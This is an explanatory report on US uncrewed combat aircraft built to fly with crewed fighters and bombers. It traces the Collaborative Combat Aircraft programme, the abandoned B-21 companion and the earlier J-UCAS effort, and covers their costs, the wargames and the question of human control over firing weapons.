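# US uncrewed combat aircraft that fly with crewed fighters and bombers: the programmes, their budgets and human control of lethal force

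## What are these aircraft, and how did the public learn of them?

Uncrewed combat aircraft are reusable aircraft that carry weapons or support combat with no one aboard. In early December 2021 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force (the service's civilian head), told Politico that he wanted two new programmes for such aircraft in the fiscal year 2023 budget. One type would fly with fighters such as the F-22 and the F-35. The other would fly with bombers such as the B-21, a stealth bomber that had not yet flown. The fighter idea grew into the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme, which went into production in June 2026.

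Kendall said that both would be "acknowledged classified programs", according to *Two New Secret Drone Programs Could Emerge*, an account of the interview by the defence news site TWZ. The government admits that such a programme exists but keeps the details secret. Finer degrees of secrecy matter most for the budget and are covered in that section. The formal disclosure would follow in the budget request early in 2022.

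The Air Force confirmed the plan on 6 December, Trimble reports in *Classified Programs For Armed UAS Sought In Fiscal 2023 Budget*. Kendall described both aircraft at a Defense One event on 9 December. Breaking Defense's *Here’s what we know about the classified drones the Air Force wants* reports his remarks and cites an unnamed Air Force source, who said the service had barely begun to define the bomber's companion.

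Outsiders could only guess at the rest. TWZ thought it very likely that one of the programmes was Skyborg, or something that grew out of it. Skyborg was an Air Force research project to build a common AI "computer brain" for several kinds of drone. Kendall's remarks give this some support, because he described existing research projects as possible "feeders" for the classified ones. TWZ also took his talk of getting the programmes "started" as a sign that he was proposing something new, rather than just acknowledging secret projects already under way. That is plausible, but it rests on one verb in an interview, and TWZ more or less assumed that some secret work was already happening. Rebecca Grant, an aerospace analyst at IRIS Independent Research, told Breaking Defense that the public would never hear very much about the bomber's companion.

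### How they differ from missiles and other drones

A cruise missile also flies a long way on a jet engine with nobody aboard, but it destroys itself at the target, while an uncrewed combat aircraft can release a weapon, land and fly again. Whoever launches a cruise missile has usually already decided to attack something. A commander can send up an uncrewed aircraft with no target in mind, keep it in the air for a while and call it home with its missiles unused. The decision to attack may therefore come after launch, in the middle of a fight.

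The MQ-9 Reaper, the propeller-driven drone that the United States has used for years to watch and strike ground targets, also returns from its missions. A crew in a ground station flies it over a radio or satellite link. People give a CCA orders too, but its onboard software works out the flying, so nobody steers it continuously. Anduril, one of the two manufacturers, says that its YFQ-44A flew semi-autonomously on its first flight, on 31 October 2025, and that no one piloted it remotely, according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time* (2026). (F stands for fighter, Q for an uncrewed aircraft, and a leading Y for a prototype.) The difference is one of degree, because a Reaper also has an autopilot.

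A CCA is a large jet, unlike the small drones that most people now picture when they hear the word. Newsday described drones in April 2024 as a daily threat in Ukraine, where many are small enough for a soldier to carry and cheap enough to crash into a target on purpose. Kendall told a House subcommittee that same month that each CCA would cost an estimated $25 million to $30 million, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Pursues 'High-Low' Approach to Drone Procurement*. The Air Force also wants small one-way drones, but counts them separately. In September 2026 Troy Meink, the current Secretary of the Air Force, spoke of special operations troops having thousands of them by 2032, according to Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026).

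### Why fly them with crewed aircraft?

The pilot of the crewed aircraft is "essentially calling plays", Kendall said on 9 December 2021, and the uncrewed aircraft carry them out as a formation. The term comes from American football, where a quarterback names a move that the team has rehearsed and each player knows his part without further instruction. Engineers would likewise program a set of plays in advance, and the pilot would choose among them. Kendall put the number of uncrewed aircraft at "nominally, up to five" for each fighter. He left open which plays to write and what the aircraft should carry.

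The unnamed Air Force source gave Breaking Defense several possibilities, which call for quite different machines:

- a "pawn" that flies ahead and tempts the enemy into revealing himself
- a carrier for sensors, which gathers data and relays communications
- a missile truck, which receives targeting information from the fighters and launches a large number of weapons
- a sophisticated small fighter able to penetrate deep into defended airspace

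The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) lists electronic warfare, such as jamming, among the missions the Air Force is considering, along with reconnaissance, targeting, and attacks on aircraft and ground targets.

All of these aircraft address the same two limits of crewed fighters, which carry only so many missiles and can reveal their position by switching on their radar. An uncrewed aircraft can fly ahead and search for the enemy while the pilot stays back with the radar off, and nobody dies if the enemy shoots down the uncrewed aircraft. It also adds missiles to the formation. Air Force officials have estimated that a CCA might cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter, which would let the service buy more of them. The Congressional Research Service links this to China's long-range missiles and air defences, which a larger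 force might overwhelm. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force Chief of Staff, has said that CCAs could also confuse enemy aircraft.

A mobile missile launcher or a ship may be visible only briefly, and Grant argued that an armed aircraft already nearby can strike before the chance passes. In Grant's example, even an 11-minute wait could be too long. This is a good argument for keeping weapons nearby, but it also puts pressure on whoever has to approve the shot, because a slow human decision uses up the time the extra aircraft saved.

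Kendall wanted uncrewed aircraft to "amplify" what the B-21 can do, because the bomber is very expensive and has a fixed payload and range. He imagined them flying in formation with it "in some loose sense", controlled by someone aboard the bomber. But a stealth bomber survives by going unnoticed, and an uncrewed aircraft that attracts attention could expose it. This is less of a problem for fighters, which can benefit from the distraction. The Air Force source said, "The last thing you want to do is draw attention to the bomber." Grant expected the design to depend heavily on what information the two aircraft can exchange, how securely, and over what distance.

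The Air Force has since chosen air-to-air combat as the main mission for the initial fleet of fighter companions, which will also give crewed fighters longer sensor reach, according to Trevithick (2026) in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*.

### The steps of an attack, and the person's place in them

To see what "calling plays" hands over to software, it helps to break an attack into steps. US forces call the sequence the kill chain, and their own wording for it is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In plainer terms, for a fight between aircraft:

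1. **Find.** A sensor picks something up, such as a radar echo or the heat of an engine.
2. **Identify.** A person or a program works out what the object is, and above all whether it is hostile.
3. **Track.** Sensors keep measuring where the object is and where it is heading, closely enough to aim a missile.
4. **Decide.** Someone judges whether the law and the orders in force permit an attack, and whether this target is worth a weapon.
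5. **Fire.** The aircraft moves into position, passes the target's data to the missile and releases it.
6. **Assess.** The attackers check whether the weapon hit and whether to shoot again.

Software can do any of these tasks. It can also do nearly all of them and leave only the decision to a person, who then depends on the results of the earlier tasks. For example, a pilot who approves an attack on an aircraft far beyond sight relies mostly on a symbol on a screen and the label that software or another crew has attached to it.

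Three common phrases describe a person's role in an attack. A weapon with a human *in* the loop fires only after a person approves that particular attack. A system with a human *on* the loop attacks by itself unless a person watching stops it. A system with a human *out of* the loop selects and attacks targets with nobody in a position to approve or stop each attack.

The phrases are convenient but imprecise. They don't specify which loop the speaker means, and a person may have no part in steering but full control over firing. They also don't specify how much the person must know or how much time they must have to think. Every guided missile blurs their meaning a little. The AIM-120, the standard US medium-range air-to-air missile, uses its own radar to home in on its target at the end of its flight, yet people still describe the pilot who chose the target as in the loop.

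The term "autonomous" is no better defined. Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Even within the Air Force, usage varies. Meink called the CCA an "autonomous fighter" in his September speech, while the service's press releases call it "semi-autonomous". Pentagon policy has formal categories for weapons, which this report covers later, with the US rules on firing them. Until then, it is safer to ask who or what performs each step.

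In a July 2026 test, a YFQ-44A took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Anduril's Lattice software received a target track, which is a running report of a target's position. An operator ordered the aircraft to attack that target, and the aircraft fired an AIM-120. Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, described this sequence in a statement that Trevithick quotes. So the aircraft could fly itself and run through the firing procedure while a person chose the one target it attacked.

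The test covered only part of the chain. According to Military Times, the target was "digital", existing only as data, and the missile was inert. Nobody had to pick out a real aircraft, tell an enemy from an airliner or assess a wreck. A Turkish Kizilelma drone and an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat had already gone further in December 2025, when each fired at a physical target drone.

In its press release *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, the U.S. Air Force promises that "CCA will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon stays with a human operator. In the same release, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's critical major weapons programmes, says the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

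These are compatible if the operator decides and the aircraft then carries out the steps of firing, as happened in July. But much depends on what the pilot is allowed to specify. A pilot who names one track has chosen the target, but if the pilot specifies an area of sky and a type of enemy aircraft, software picks the targets within those limits. An official could still say, with some justification, that a human made the decision. Arms Control Today describes CCAs that will seek out enemy interceptors and air defences and, "when authorized by the pilot, engage them on their own", a description that would fit either arrangement.

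### Where matters stand in December 2026

In June the Air Force ordered production of both fighter companions, the FQ-42A from General Atomics and the FQ-44A from Anduril. It bought the software that turns orders into tactics separately, under other contracts. It plans to buy over 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually field about 1,000, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. In September Meink set a goal of at least 500 in service by 2032 and used the new names for the FQ-42A, Vengeance, and the FQ-44A, Fury.

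In October, a flight test put Kendall's football analogy into practice. An F-22 pilot, acting as an airborne "quarterback", gave high-level directives to a YFQ-44A, whose software turned them into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). Most recently, General Atomics' YFQ-42A launched an AIM-120 missile from an internal weapons bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). The target was again a digital one over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). The bomber's companion has a separate history.

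The Air Force says a human operator will always decide whether to fire these weapons. The July shot is consistent with that, but it involved only one target, which someone had already picked out. Outsiders would find the claim hard to check, because so far the promise of human control and the public accounts of the tests come from the Air Force and its contractors. Kendall warned in his original announcement that the details would stay secret, and the limits that a pilot may set before the software takes over are that kind of detail.

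## Why did the United States abandon its first combat drones and then start again?

The Pentagon had built and flown uncrewed combat aircraft almost two decades before Kendall's announcement, and then cancelled the programme. In 1999 the Navy and the Air Force each began a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The Navy wanted an aircraft that could slip into defended airspace and find targets for crewed jets, according to Gertler's *History of the Navy UCLASS Program Requirements* (2015). The Air Force's project came to concentrate on destroying the air defences themselves. Congress was keen too. It set a goal that a third of the military's deep-strike force should be uncrewed by 2010, as GAO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2006) recalls. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.)

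### What the first aircraft could do

Boeing built two X-45As for the Air Force project. They were small, stealthy, tailless jets with weapons bays, and the first flew in May 2002. Northrop Grumman built a single X-47A on its own initiative, which flew under the Navy project in February 2003. By then the Office of the Secretary of Defense had ordered the services to merge their efforts. DARPA ran the merged programme, called Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems (J-UCAS). Its $5 billion plan called for six larger aircraft, a trial of their military value from 2007, and decisions in 2010 on whether to develop them for service.

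The X-45A's operator gave it tasks through a point-and-click display instead of flying it with a stick. In April 2004 an X-45A hit a ground target with an inert 250-pound guided bomb, according to the Air Force Test Center's *X-45A Joint Unmanned Combat Aerial System Performed Weapons Release Test*. That August a single operator supervised both aircraft in flight at once, a first according to the programme's press release, *X-45A Demonstrates First Multi-Vehicle Operations* (2004).

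The last demonstration, which Boeing (2005) described in a news release, came closest to a real mission. Planners assigned the two aircraft a set of ground radars and missile launchers to attack within an area of 30 by 60 miles. The operator approved a route, and the aircraft flew in. An unexpected simulated missile site then switched on. The aircraft avoided it, compared their positions, weapons and fuel to determine which should attack, and waited for the operator's permission before attacking. Anduril's missile test 21 years later worked in much the same way, with a person authorising the attack and software handling the rest.

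The targets were simulated, however, and the planners had supplied most of their positions. Some later accounts make the tests sound more warlike than they were. The War Zone's *The Alarming Case of the USAF's Mysteriously Missing Unmanned Combat Air Vehicles* says an X-45 destroyed its simulated target with GPS-guided bombs in February 2005, but the Air Force Test Center describes the weapons on that flight as "notional". The two aircraft made 64 flights, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. The tests showed that software could divide a task between aircraft, but they could not show how the software would cope with an enemy trying to fool it.

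J-UCAS was losing funding even as its flights went well. Congress cut the Air Force's share by almost half for fiscal year 2005, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*. In December 2004 the Office of the Secretary of Defense cut another $1.1 billion from the programme's planned funding and moved its leadership to the Air Force, adding about 19 months to the schedule. In February 2006 the Pentagon's four-yearly strategy review ended the joint programme. The Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2006) records the termination and the transfer of $1,830.5 million to a Navy budget line for 2007 to 2011.

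### From carrier landings to a tanker

The Navy used the work it had inherited to test whether such an aircraft could operate from a ship. Northrop Grumman built the X-47B, a larger successor to the X-47A, and in 2013 it took off from an aircraft carrier and landed on one. In 2015 it refuelled autonomously in mid-air. The Navy spent more than $1.4 billion on the demonstration and had meanwhile begun planning UCLASS, an operational aircraft for surveillance and strike.

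UCLASS began in 2011 as an aircraft that could survive in heavily defended airspace. In December 2012 the Pentagon's requirements council, a body of senior officers that approves what new weapons must do, changed the requirements. It put affordability first and asked mainly for surveillance in areas where the aircraft would not come under fire. The new requirements set a limit of $150 million on the total cost of the aircraft needed to keep one patrol going at 600 nautical miles. Gertler reports that a Pentagon official responsible for drones attributed the loss of strike capability to "fiscal realities".

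In 2016 the Navy gave up on an uncrewed strike aircraft and chose to develop a tanker, which became Boeing's MQ-25 Stingray. Northrop Grumman had spent several years trying to sell the Navy the X-47B as a combat aircraft, according to The Strategist's *We’ve probably just seen the USAF’s secret electromagnetic attacker* (2026). The X-47B could already land on a ship, but the Navy decided to pay for something less ambitious.

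### Why the Air Force stopped

The Air Force's retreat is harder to explain, because it had no comparable public programme for about a decade. The best-documented explanation is that the services wanted different aircraft. Axe's *Who Killed the Killer Drone* (2006), written within months of the decision, quotes a report by Jane's that the Air Force found the planned weapon load of 4,500 pounds too small for an aircraft with such long range. The Air Force had already enlarged its version several times. The Navy wanted an aircraft closer in size to its existing fighters, first for reconnaissance and later to support ground troops.

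Consistent with this account, the Pentagon then told the Air Force to field a new long-range strike aircraft by 2018 and set a goal that about 45 percent of the future long-range strike force should be uncrewed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Long Range Strike and the JUCAS* reports that the service asked for roughly $1.2 billion to continue that research. The magazine's *We'll Meet Again, J-UCAS* reports that Michael Wynne, then Secretary of the Air Force, suggested the service might later buy the Navy's aircraft if it worked. But the Pentagon cancelled the new bomber in 2009, and the programme that replaced it led to the B-21. The Air Force had tied its hopes for uncrewed strike to a bomber, which partly explains the gap.

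A less flattering theory is that the Air Force was protecting the F-35, which it was then trying to keep funded. An unnamed source told Axe's publication that officials had admitted this off the record. The source argued that a small bomb has the same range whichever aircraft drops it, so the aircraft with the stealthier shape is more likely to survive, and that the planned X-45C had the stealthier shape. The theory is plausible because the two aircraft would have competed for the same missions. But the source referred to the X-45 team as "we" and was relaying private remarks by others. The budget document shows J-UCAS money going to the Navy and shows none going to the F-35.

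Critics also blame the Air Force's pilot-centric culture. *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says this culture made the service a "stubborn laggard" in adopting remotely crewed drones. Ehrhard's *Air Force UAVs* gives considerable evidence against the general charge. From the early 1960s the service operated drones for the National Reconnaissance Office, a then-secret spy-satellite agency that spent billions on them. His history ends in 2000, so it does not cover what happened in 2006. The 45 percent goal is hard to reconcile with outright hostility to drones, but culture may still have made an uncrewed aircraft easier to give up when money ran short.

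Immature technology was probably the least important reason for abandoning the aircraft. GAO warned in 2003 that the Air Force was rushing its aircraft into production before the technology was ready, and it supported the merger because that slowed the schedule. In 2006 it was still asking for proof before any large purchase. The demonstration programme was meant to supply that proof, so GAO's concerns were a reason to continue it rather than end it.

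### Did the work move into secret programmes?

Many people who follow military aviation suspect that the Air Force never stopped developing combat drones. Teal Group (2018), a market analysis firm, found it "unbelievable" that the service had simply lost interest. The War Zone pointed to the RQ-170, a stealthy drone spotted in Afghanistan in 2007, a year after J-UCAS ended. The site also found it odd that the Air Force retired the F-117 stealth attack aircraft in 2008 without complaint or an obvious successor.

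The newest version of the argument appeared in The Strategist in January 2026. It rests on a slide from a 2010 Air Force briefing that lists long-range strike projects, with proposals in italics. Three are in ordinary type, which suggests that they already had funding. One was a stealthy reconnaissance aircraft that outsiders now know as the RQ-180. Another was an aircraft for jamming radars from inside defended airspace, which the article links to a triangular aircraft that a hobbyist had recently filmed in infrared over the Mojave Desert. The article also treats the fate of the X-45C as an open question. Boeing built one under a J-UCAS contract that left no money for flight tests, flew it once in 2011 with company funds, and then stopped talking about it.

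The slide is evidence that a secret jamming project existed in 2010, but the rest is inference. A blurred triangle doesn't show whether the aircraft has a pilot, and the article notes that the X-45C had a differently shaped rear edge. The War Zone's *No Flying Wing UCAVs Being Developed By U.S. Air Force* quotes General David Allvin, a former Air Force chief of staff, as saying "we have some capabilities" for uncrewed aircraft that work apart from crewed ones. His remark could refer to almost anything. The United States certainly had secret reconnaissance drones in these years, but nobody has publicly shown that it had a secret armed one descended from J-UCAS.

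### Starting again from the price

When the Air Force Research Laboratory returned to the idea in the mid-2010s, its Low-Cost Attritable Aircraft Technology programme aimed for aircraft that cost about $3 million each. ("Attritable" is Pentagon jargon for something that a commander would like to get back but can accept losing.) Doug Meador, the programme's deputy manager, said in 2020 that his team started with cost as the requirement and then tried to get as much performance as possible for the money. The J-UCAS aircraft, by contrast, had kept growing.

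The research produced the XQ-58A Valkyrie, a small jet from the drone maker Kratos, which first flew in March 2019. The research then contributed to Skyborg, the "computer brain" project that TWZ connected with Kendall's announcement. Skyborg's software first flew in April 2021 on another small Kratos jet, the UTAP-22 Mako. It followed navigation commands and stayed inside set boundaries. Two months later the Air Force flew it on a much larger General Atomics aircraft, the MQ-20 Avenger. These basic exercises showed that the service could run the same software on aircraft from different makers.

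General Atomics, meanwhile, worked on a common airframe from which engineers could derive several versions. The laboratory had in mind a slower version to carry sensors for long periods and a faster, more agile one to carry weapons. The sensor version became the XQ-67A, which first flew in February 2024, and General Atomics based its CCA bid on it. DARPA ran a separate project on AI dogfighting, which a later section covers. According to CSIS, the CCA programme was set to spend more in its first two years than its six main forerunners had spent in ten years.

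### The case for numbers

The Air Force had 4,729 active fighters in 1968, about 3,939 in 1991 and about 2,091 in 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Force Fighter Force Structure* (2026). In May 2026 Meink told Congress that it had 1,098, below the legal minimum of 1,145. The 2026 figure covers only "combat-coded" aircraft, which belong to units with a wartime mission, so comparing it with the earlier figures overstates the drop. The fighters are 27.4 years old on average, and the service wants to have 1,558 by 2035.

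Old aircraft also spend more time under repair. Between 1994 and 2024, the average age of all Air Force aircraft rose from 17.2 to 31.7 years, and the share available at a given time fell from 72.9 to 53.9 percent. The shortage is worst for the F-22, the fighter built specifically to defeat other aircraft. Only 120 are combat-coded, according to the Mitchell Institute's *Logistics While Under Attack* (2025).

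The fighter shortage may ease. The Congressional Budget Office's *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military's Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040* shows the fleet across all the services shrinking to about 3,000 by 2029, then growing to 3,600 by 2040. The first CCAs would arrive near the low point. The Air Force says they will add to its crewed fighters without replacing any, and the House and Senate committee versions of the 2027 defence bill both exclude them from the fighter count, so officially they don't fill the gap.

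The numbers worry planners so much because of China. Some analysts expect it to have around 1,000 J-20 stealth fighters by 2030. Gunzinger, Stutzriem and Sweetman (2024), in *The Need for Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Disruptive Air Warfare*, describe how the rest of China's air defences work together. KJ-500 radar aircraft spot distant targets and pass them to fighters and ships. The fighters carry the PL-15, a missile with at least the range of the latest AIM-120, and the much larger PL-17, which has an estimated range of up to 215 nautical miles and threatens the tankers that American fighters depend on. China's newest large warships each have 112 missile tubes. Its ballistic and cruise missiles can also hit American aircraft on the ground.

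Buying enough crewed fighters to match all this would be too expensive. An F-35 costs the Pentagon $80 million to $110 million, and Kendall expected its successor to cost "multiple hundreds of millions". He wanted a CCA to cost at most a third as much as an F-35, or about $27 million, according to Defense One's *Robot wingmen vs. China* (2024).

An uncrewed aircraft can be cheaper for sound engineering reasons. It needs no cockpit, so its fuselage can be smaller. By a rule of thumb from Gunzinger and colleagues, if it stays below the speed of sound and avoids hard turns, it needs only half the empty weight and half the engine thrust of a supersonic fighter to carry the same weapons the same distance. It also doesn't have to fly every week to keep a pilot in practice, so its parts don't need to last for decades.

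### A wargame over Taiwan

The most detailed public attempt to work out how to use such aircraft is a wargame that the Mitchell Institute ran in July 2023. Defence companies sponsor the institute, which belongs to the Air & Space Forces Association, a group that promotes air power. Three teams of Air Force and industry experts planned air operations for a war over Taiwan in 2030. They could use existing fighters and ten imaginary CCA designs, in price bands of $2 million to $15 million, $15 million to $40 million, and above $40 million.

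All three teams sent large numbers of CCAs in first. One team, assigned to clear the sky of Chinese fighters and KJ-500s, planned an opening wave of 110 expendable aircraft and 30 larger jamming aircraft. The expendable aircraft were about the size of a long-range cruise missile, carried two air-to-air missiles each and had no landing gear. Some would imitate formations of crewed fighters so that the Chinese would switch on their radars and waste missiles. Others would listen for radar signals or wait for the KJ-500s. In the next wave, four F-22s would fly with eight reusable CCAs, and eight F-35s with sixteen. Each reusable CCA carried six AIM-120s.

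The team called its control arrangement "human-on-the-loop", but human controllers reviewed the sensor data before clearing an attack, which most people would call "in the loop". The players also debated whether to let the aircraft hunt alone, which they compared to firing an AIM-120 missile with an extra booster. This choice matters more with 110 aircraft, because having a person approve every shot requires enough people and working radio links.

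The experts agreed that CCAs would not reduce the need for modern crewed fighters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Wargames Show CCA Could Have Huge Influence in a Pacific War*, which comes from the same association, reports that participants said the drones made China use up large numbers of missiles in the game. The organisers had set the range, stealth and rough cost of every aircraft beforehand. The game is therefore useful evidence of what experienced planners would do with cheap, capable aircraft, but it did not test whether anyone can build them at those prices.

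The sponsors' interests also matter. A finding that the Air Force needs thousands of drones and as many fighters as before suits nearly every company that sells it aircraft. The preference for cheap designs, which Defense One presented as the main lesson, came from Robert Winkler, who had played on one of the teams and was an executive at Kratos, which makes some of the cheapest aircraft of this kind.

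### Can an aircraft be cheap enough to lose and still be useful?

Winkler said his team tended to use CCAs that cost around $10 million. Suppose that such an aircraft can fly only once, while a $27 million aircraft returns from each mission unless the enemy shoots it down. If the enemy shoots down one in ten on each mission, the reusable aircraft will fly ten missions on average, at an airframe cost of $2.7 million per mission. The expendable one costs $10 million per mission, so it is cheaper only if the reusable aircraft's loss rate exceeds about 37 percent per mission. This comparison leaves out fuel, repairs and differences in payload, but it helps explain why the teams used expendable aircraft in the first days, when they expected severe losses, and reusable ones later.

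Losses on the ground complicate the comparison between reusable and expendable aircraft. Gunzinger said that in another Mitchell wargame, the American side would have lost more aircraft to Chinese missile attacks on bases than to air combat, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight*. A reusable aircraft that needs a runway may be destroyed before its second mission, while a small expendable one can take off from a rocket launcher on an island.

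But the cheap aircraft's short range made it harder to get to the fight. The expendable type in the 2023 game could fly a little over 650 nautical miles, and the players expected American radar aircraft to stay 600 to 800 miles from the Taiwan Strait for safety. They therefore launched the CCAs from B-52 bombers and F-15EX fighters, or from sites in the Philippines, Palau and Japan. Some players wanted to extend the expendable type's range to 1,000 miles. The drone's price doesn't include the cost of the bombers, the island sites and the supplies for them. The reusable type could fly 3,000 miles and had better stealth and its own radar, but those features make aircraft expensive.

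Prices have risen as the Air Force has asked for more capable drones. The early research had a goal of $3 million per aircraft, which had become $25 million to $30 million by 2024. Kendall strongly opposed an attempt in the House of Representatives to write the old figure into law. The Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, is a discouraging precedent. The Air Force switched to a bigger version with better sensors before it had finished developing them. GAO found that by 2006 the cost per aircraft had risen 75 percent and the planned number had fallen 19 percent.

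CSIS argues that the industry is partly responsible for the trade-off. Using a standard government cost model, NASA estimated that a rocket with the performance of SpaceX's Falcon 9 would cost almost $4 billion to develop. SpaceX had spent about $400 million, including the cost of an earlier rocket. Aircraft makers might find similar savings without giving up range or stealth, though a rocket company's success is only indirect evidence of that. CSIS leaves open whether $25 million is the right price for a CCA.

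The Air Force seems to have decided that the cheapest aircraft would not meet its needs. By early 2024 it had hired five companies to design CCAs, but not Kratos, which makes the Valkyrie. Defense One suggested that the service may have wanted a larger aircraft with a more powerful engine.

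## What became of the two programmes announced in 2021?

The Air Force gave up on the bomber's companion within eight months, at least in the form Kendall had described. It ordered the fighter's companion into production in June 2026. In early 2022 Kendall was describing both as long-range, expensive aircraft, but the fighter's companion later became much cheaper.

### The bomber's companion

In December 2021 Kendall wanted the B-21 to operate with up to five uncrewed aircraft, which would not necessarily fly beside it, Host reported in *US Air Force wants manned-unmanned teaming for B-21*. On 3 March 2022 Kendall said the aircraft would have "comparable range" to the B-21 and a "payload to be determined", and should cost no more than half as much as the bomber, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He called the project "more speculative" than the uncrewed aircraft planned for the fighter.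 He also expected its funding to start in fiscal year 2024, a year later than he had told Politico. The new aircraft would add to the planned fleet of B-21s without replacing any.

Kendall said the figure of half a B-21's price came from his long experience with weapon costs, not from a detailed analysis, and that he would love to pay a quarter or an eighth. The magazine put the bomber's price ceiling at $713.6 million in 2022 dollars, which would allow about $357 million for its companion. Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force B-21 and NGAD Programs Spawn Autonomous Shadow Aircraft* used a lower average price and arrived at about $320 million, roughly the cost of four F-35As. Kendall still thought a commander might sacrifice such an aircraft for a major operational advantage. The Air Force Research Laboratory had used the word "attritable" for aircraft costing $2 million to $20 million.

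In a market survey that February, the Air Force had asked companies for a subsonic aircraft that had a range of at least 1,500 nautical miles, carried at least 4,000 pounds and could operate among dense enemy radars and infrared sensors. Aviation Week noted that this resembled the X-47B and the X-45C, designs from the programme that the Pentagon ended in 2006. Mark Gunzinger of the Mitchell Institute expected the real requirement to be 3,000 nautical miles and 10,000 pounds. Randall Walden, whose office was developing the B-21, said that the uncrewed aircraft had to match the bomber's range, endurance and speed, and fly ahead of it into defended airspace.

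All this probably could not have been cheap. An aircraft that flies as far as a bomber has to carry a lot of fuel, and Walden acknowledged that it might need large wings to hold the fuel. Most of the savings would have to come from leaving out some of the B-21's capabilities, and Kendall said that people were still arguing over which ones.

In the summer of 2022, Kendall abandoned the idea of a drone wingman for the B-21 during an interview at the Royal International Air Tattoo, an air show in England. Breaking Defense's *Air Force scraps B-21 drone wingman concept* quotes him as saying that a companion with similar range was "not turning out to be cost effective" and that "it looks like we're not going to go that direction". *Frank Kendall* (Edwards, 2022) dates the story to 16 July 2022.

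Kendall said that removing the crew can make a small aircraft much cheaper, but that in a large one the crew accounts for only a small fraction of the weight and cost. His reasoning is sound, because two pilots, their seats and their air supply need about the same space in any aircraft, and in a bomber that is very little compared with the fuel and weapons. But this was just as true in March, when he still hoped for half price, so presumably the Air Force had hoped to leave out enough other equipment, and half a year of analysis convinced it that it couldn't.

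Kendall rejected only an aircraft with the B-21's range, while the project was still a concept. He said that other ideas for the bomber's "family of systems", the aircraft and weapons that support it, looked interesting, but that he couldn't discuss them. The following month, experts at a three-day workshop concluded that cheaper, less sophisticated drones could still be useful to the B-21, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unmanned bomber escort*.

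Officials have since neither ruled out an uncrewed companion for the B-21 nor committed to one. General Stephen Davis took over the Air Force's bomber command in November 2025 and gave his first interview to TWZ. In *B-21 Raider Future Insights From Global Strike Command’s Top General*, he says that CCAs will go to fighters first and might join the B-21 later. He says range is still the obstacle, because bombers fly some missions all the way from the continental United States and CCAs can't go that far. The Air Force still has much the same problem as in 2022, because a companion that can keep up with the bomber costs too much.

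Davis also expects the B-21 to fly with the F-47, the Air Force's next crewed fighter, in some circumstances. The F-47 is supposed to direct CCAs, so the bomber might benefit from uncrewed aircraft that the fighter controls, though Davis didn't say this. The B-21's designers also allowed for flying it without a crew, which Davis called "a future capability". In July 2026 the Air Force confirmed that two pilots will fly the bomber, according to Singsit (2026), in *US Air Force confirms B-21 Raider will have two-pilot crew*.

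TWZ asked Davis what else belonged to the bomber's family of systems, and he said that was classified. He would probably have given the same answer whether or not a secret companion existed, and nobody has publicly shown that one does.

### How the fighter's companion became affordable

In March 2022 Kendall also set a target for the fighter's uncrewed companion to cost half as much as the next crewed fighter. The Congressional Budget Office had expected that fighter to cost about $300 million, so Aviation Week estimated the companion's cost at about $150 million. Two years later the target for a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) was less than $30 million, about a fifth of what Kendall's original target implied.

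He had been more confident about the fighter's companion from the start. In March 2022 he told Aviation Week that he was "quite convinced" a mix of crewed and uncrewed aircraft would be cost-effective for fighters, but only "hopeful" about bombers. When he dropped the bomber's companion in July, he said he was still excited about the fighter's.

For planning purposes, the Air Force assumed two CCAs for each of 500 fighters, or 1,000 in total. By July 2024, it aimed to field at least that many by the late 2030s, according to *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen* (Albon, 2024).

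The five companies working on designs in January 2024 were Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. In April the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build and test prototypes. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew on 27 August 2025, as Shephard Media's *US combat drone plan rushes forward with first flight and selection* reports. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed on 31 October. Defense One's *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* attributes the months-long delay to Anduril's push to have semi-autonomous software ready.

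Meink said in September 2026 that the aircraft had gone from contract to first flight in fewer than 18 months. That is true of General Atomics' aircraft. Anduril's took slightly longer, at 556 days from the start of development, which is still very fast for a military jet, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *US Air Force : le drone Fury d'Anduril tire pour la première fois* (2026).

### Both designs go into production

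On 17 June 2026 the Air Force gave General Atomics and Anduril contracts to finish development and start production. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that these were new awards, for which all five original companies could bid again. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the service's fighter programmes, said the Air Force judged the bids on schedule, cost and performance. General Atomics and Anduril had already spent two years building and flying prototypes under government contracts, so it would have been surprising if anyone else had won.

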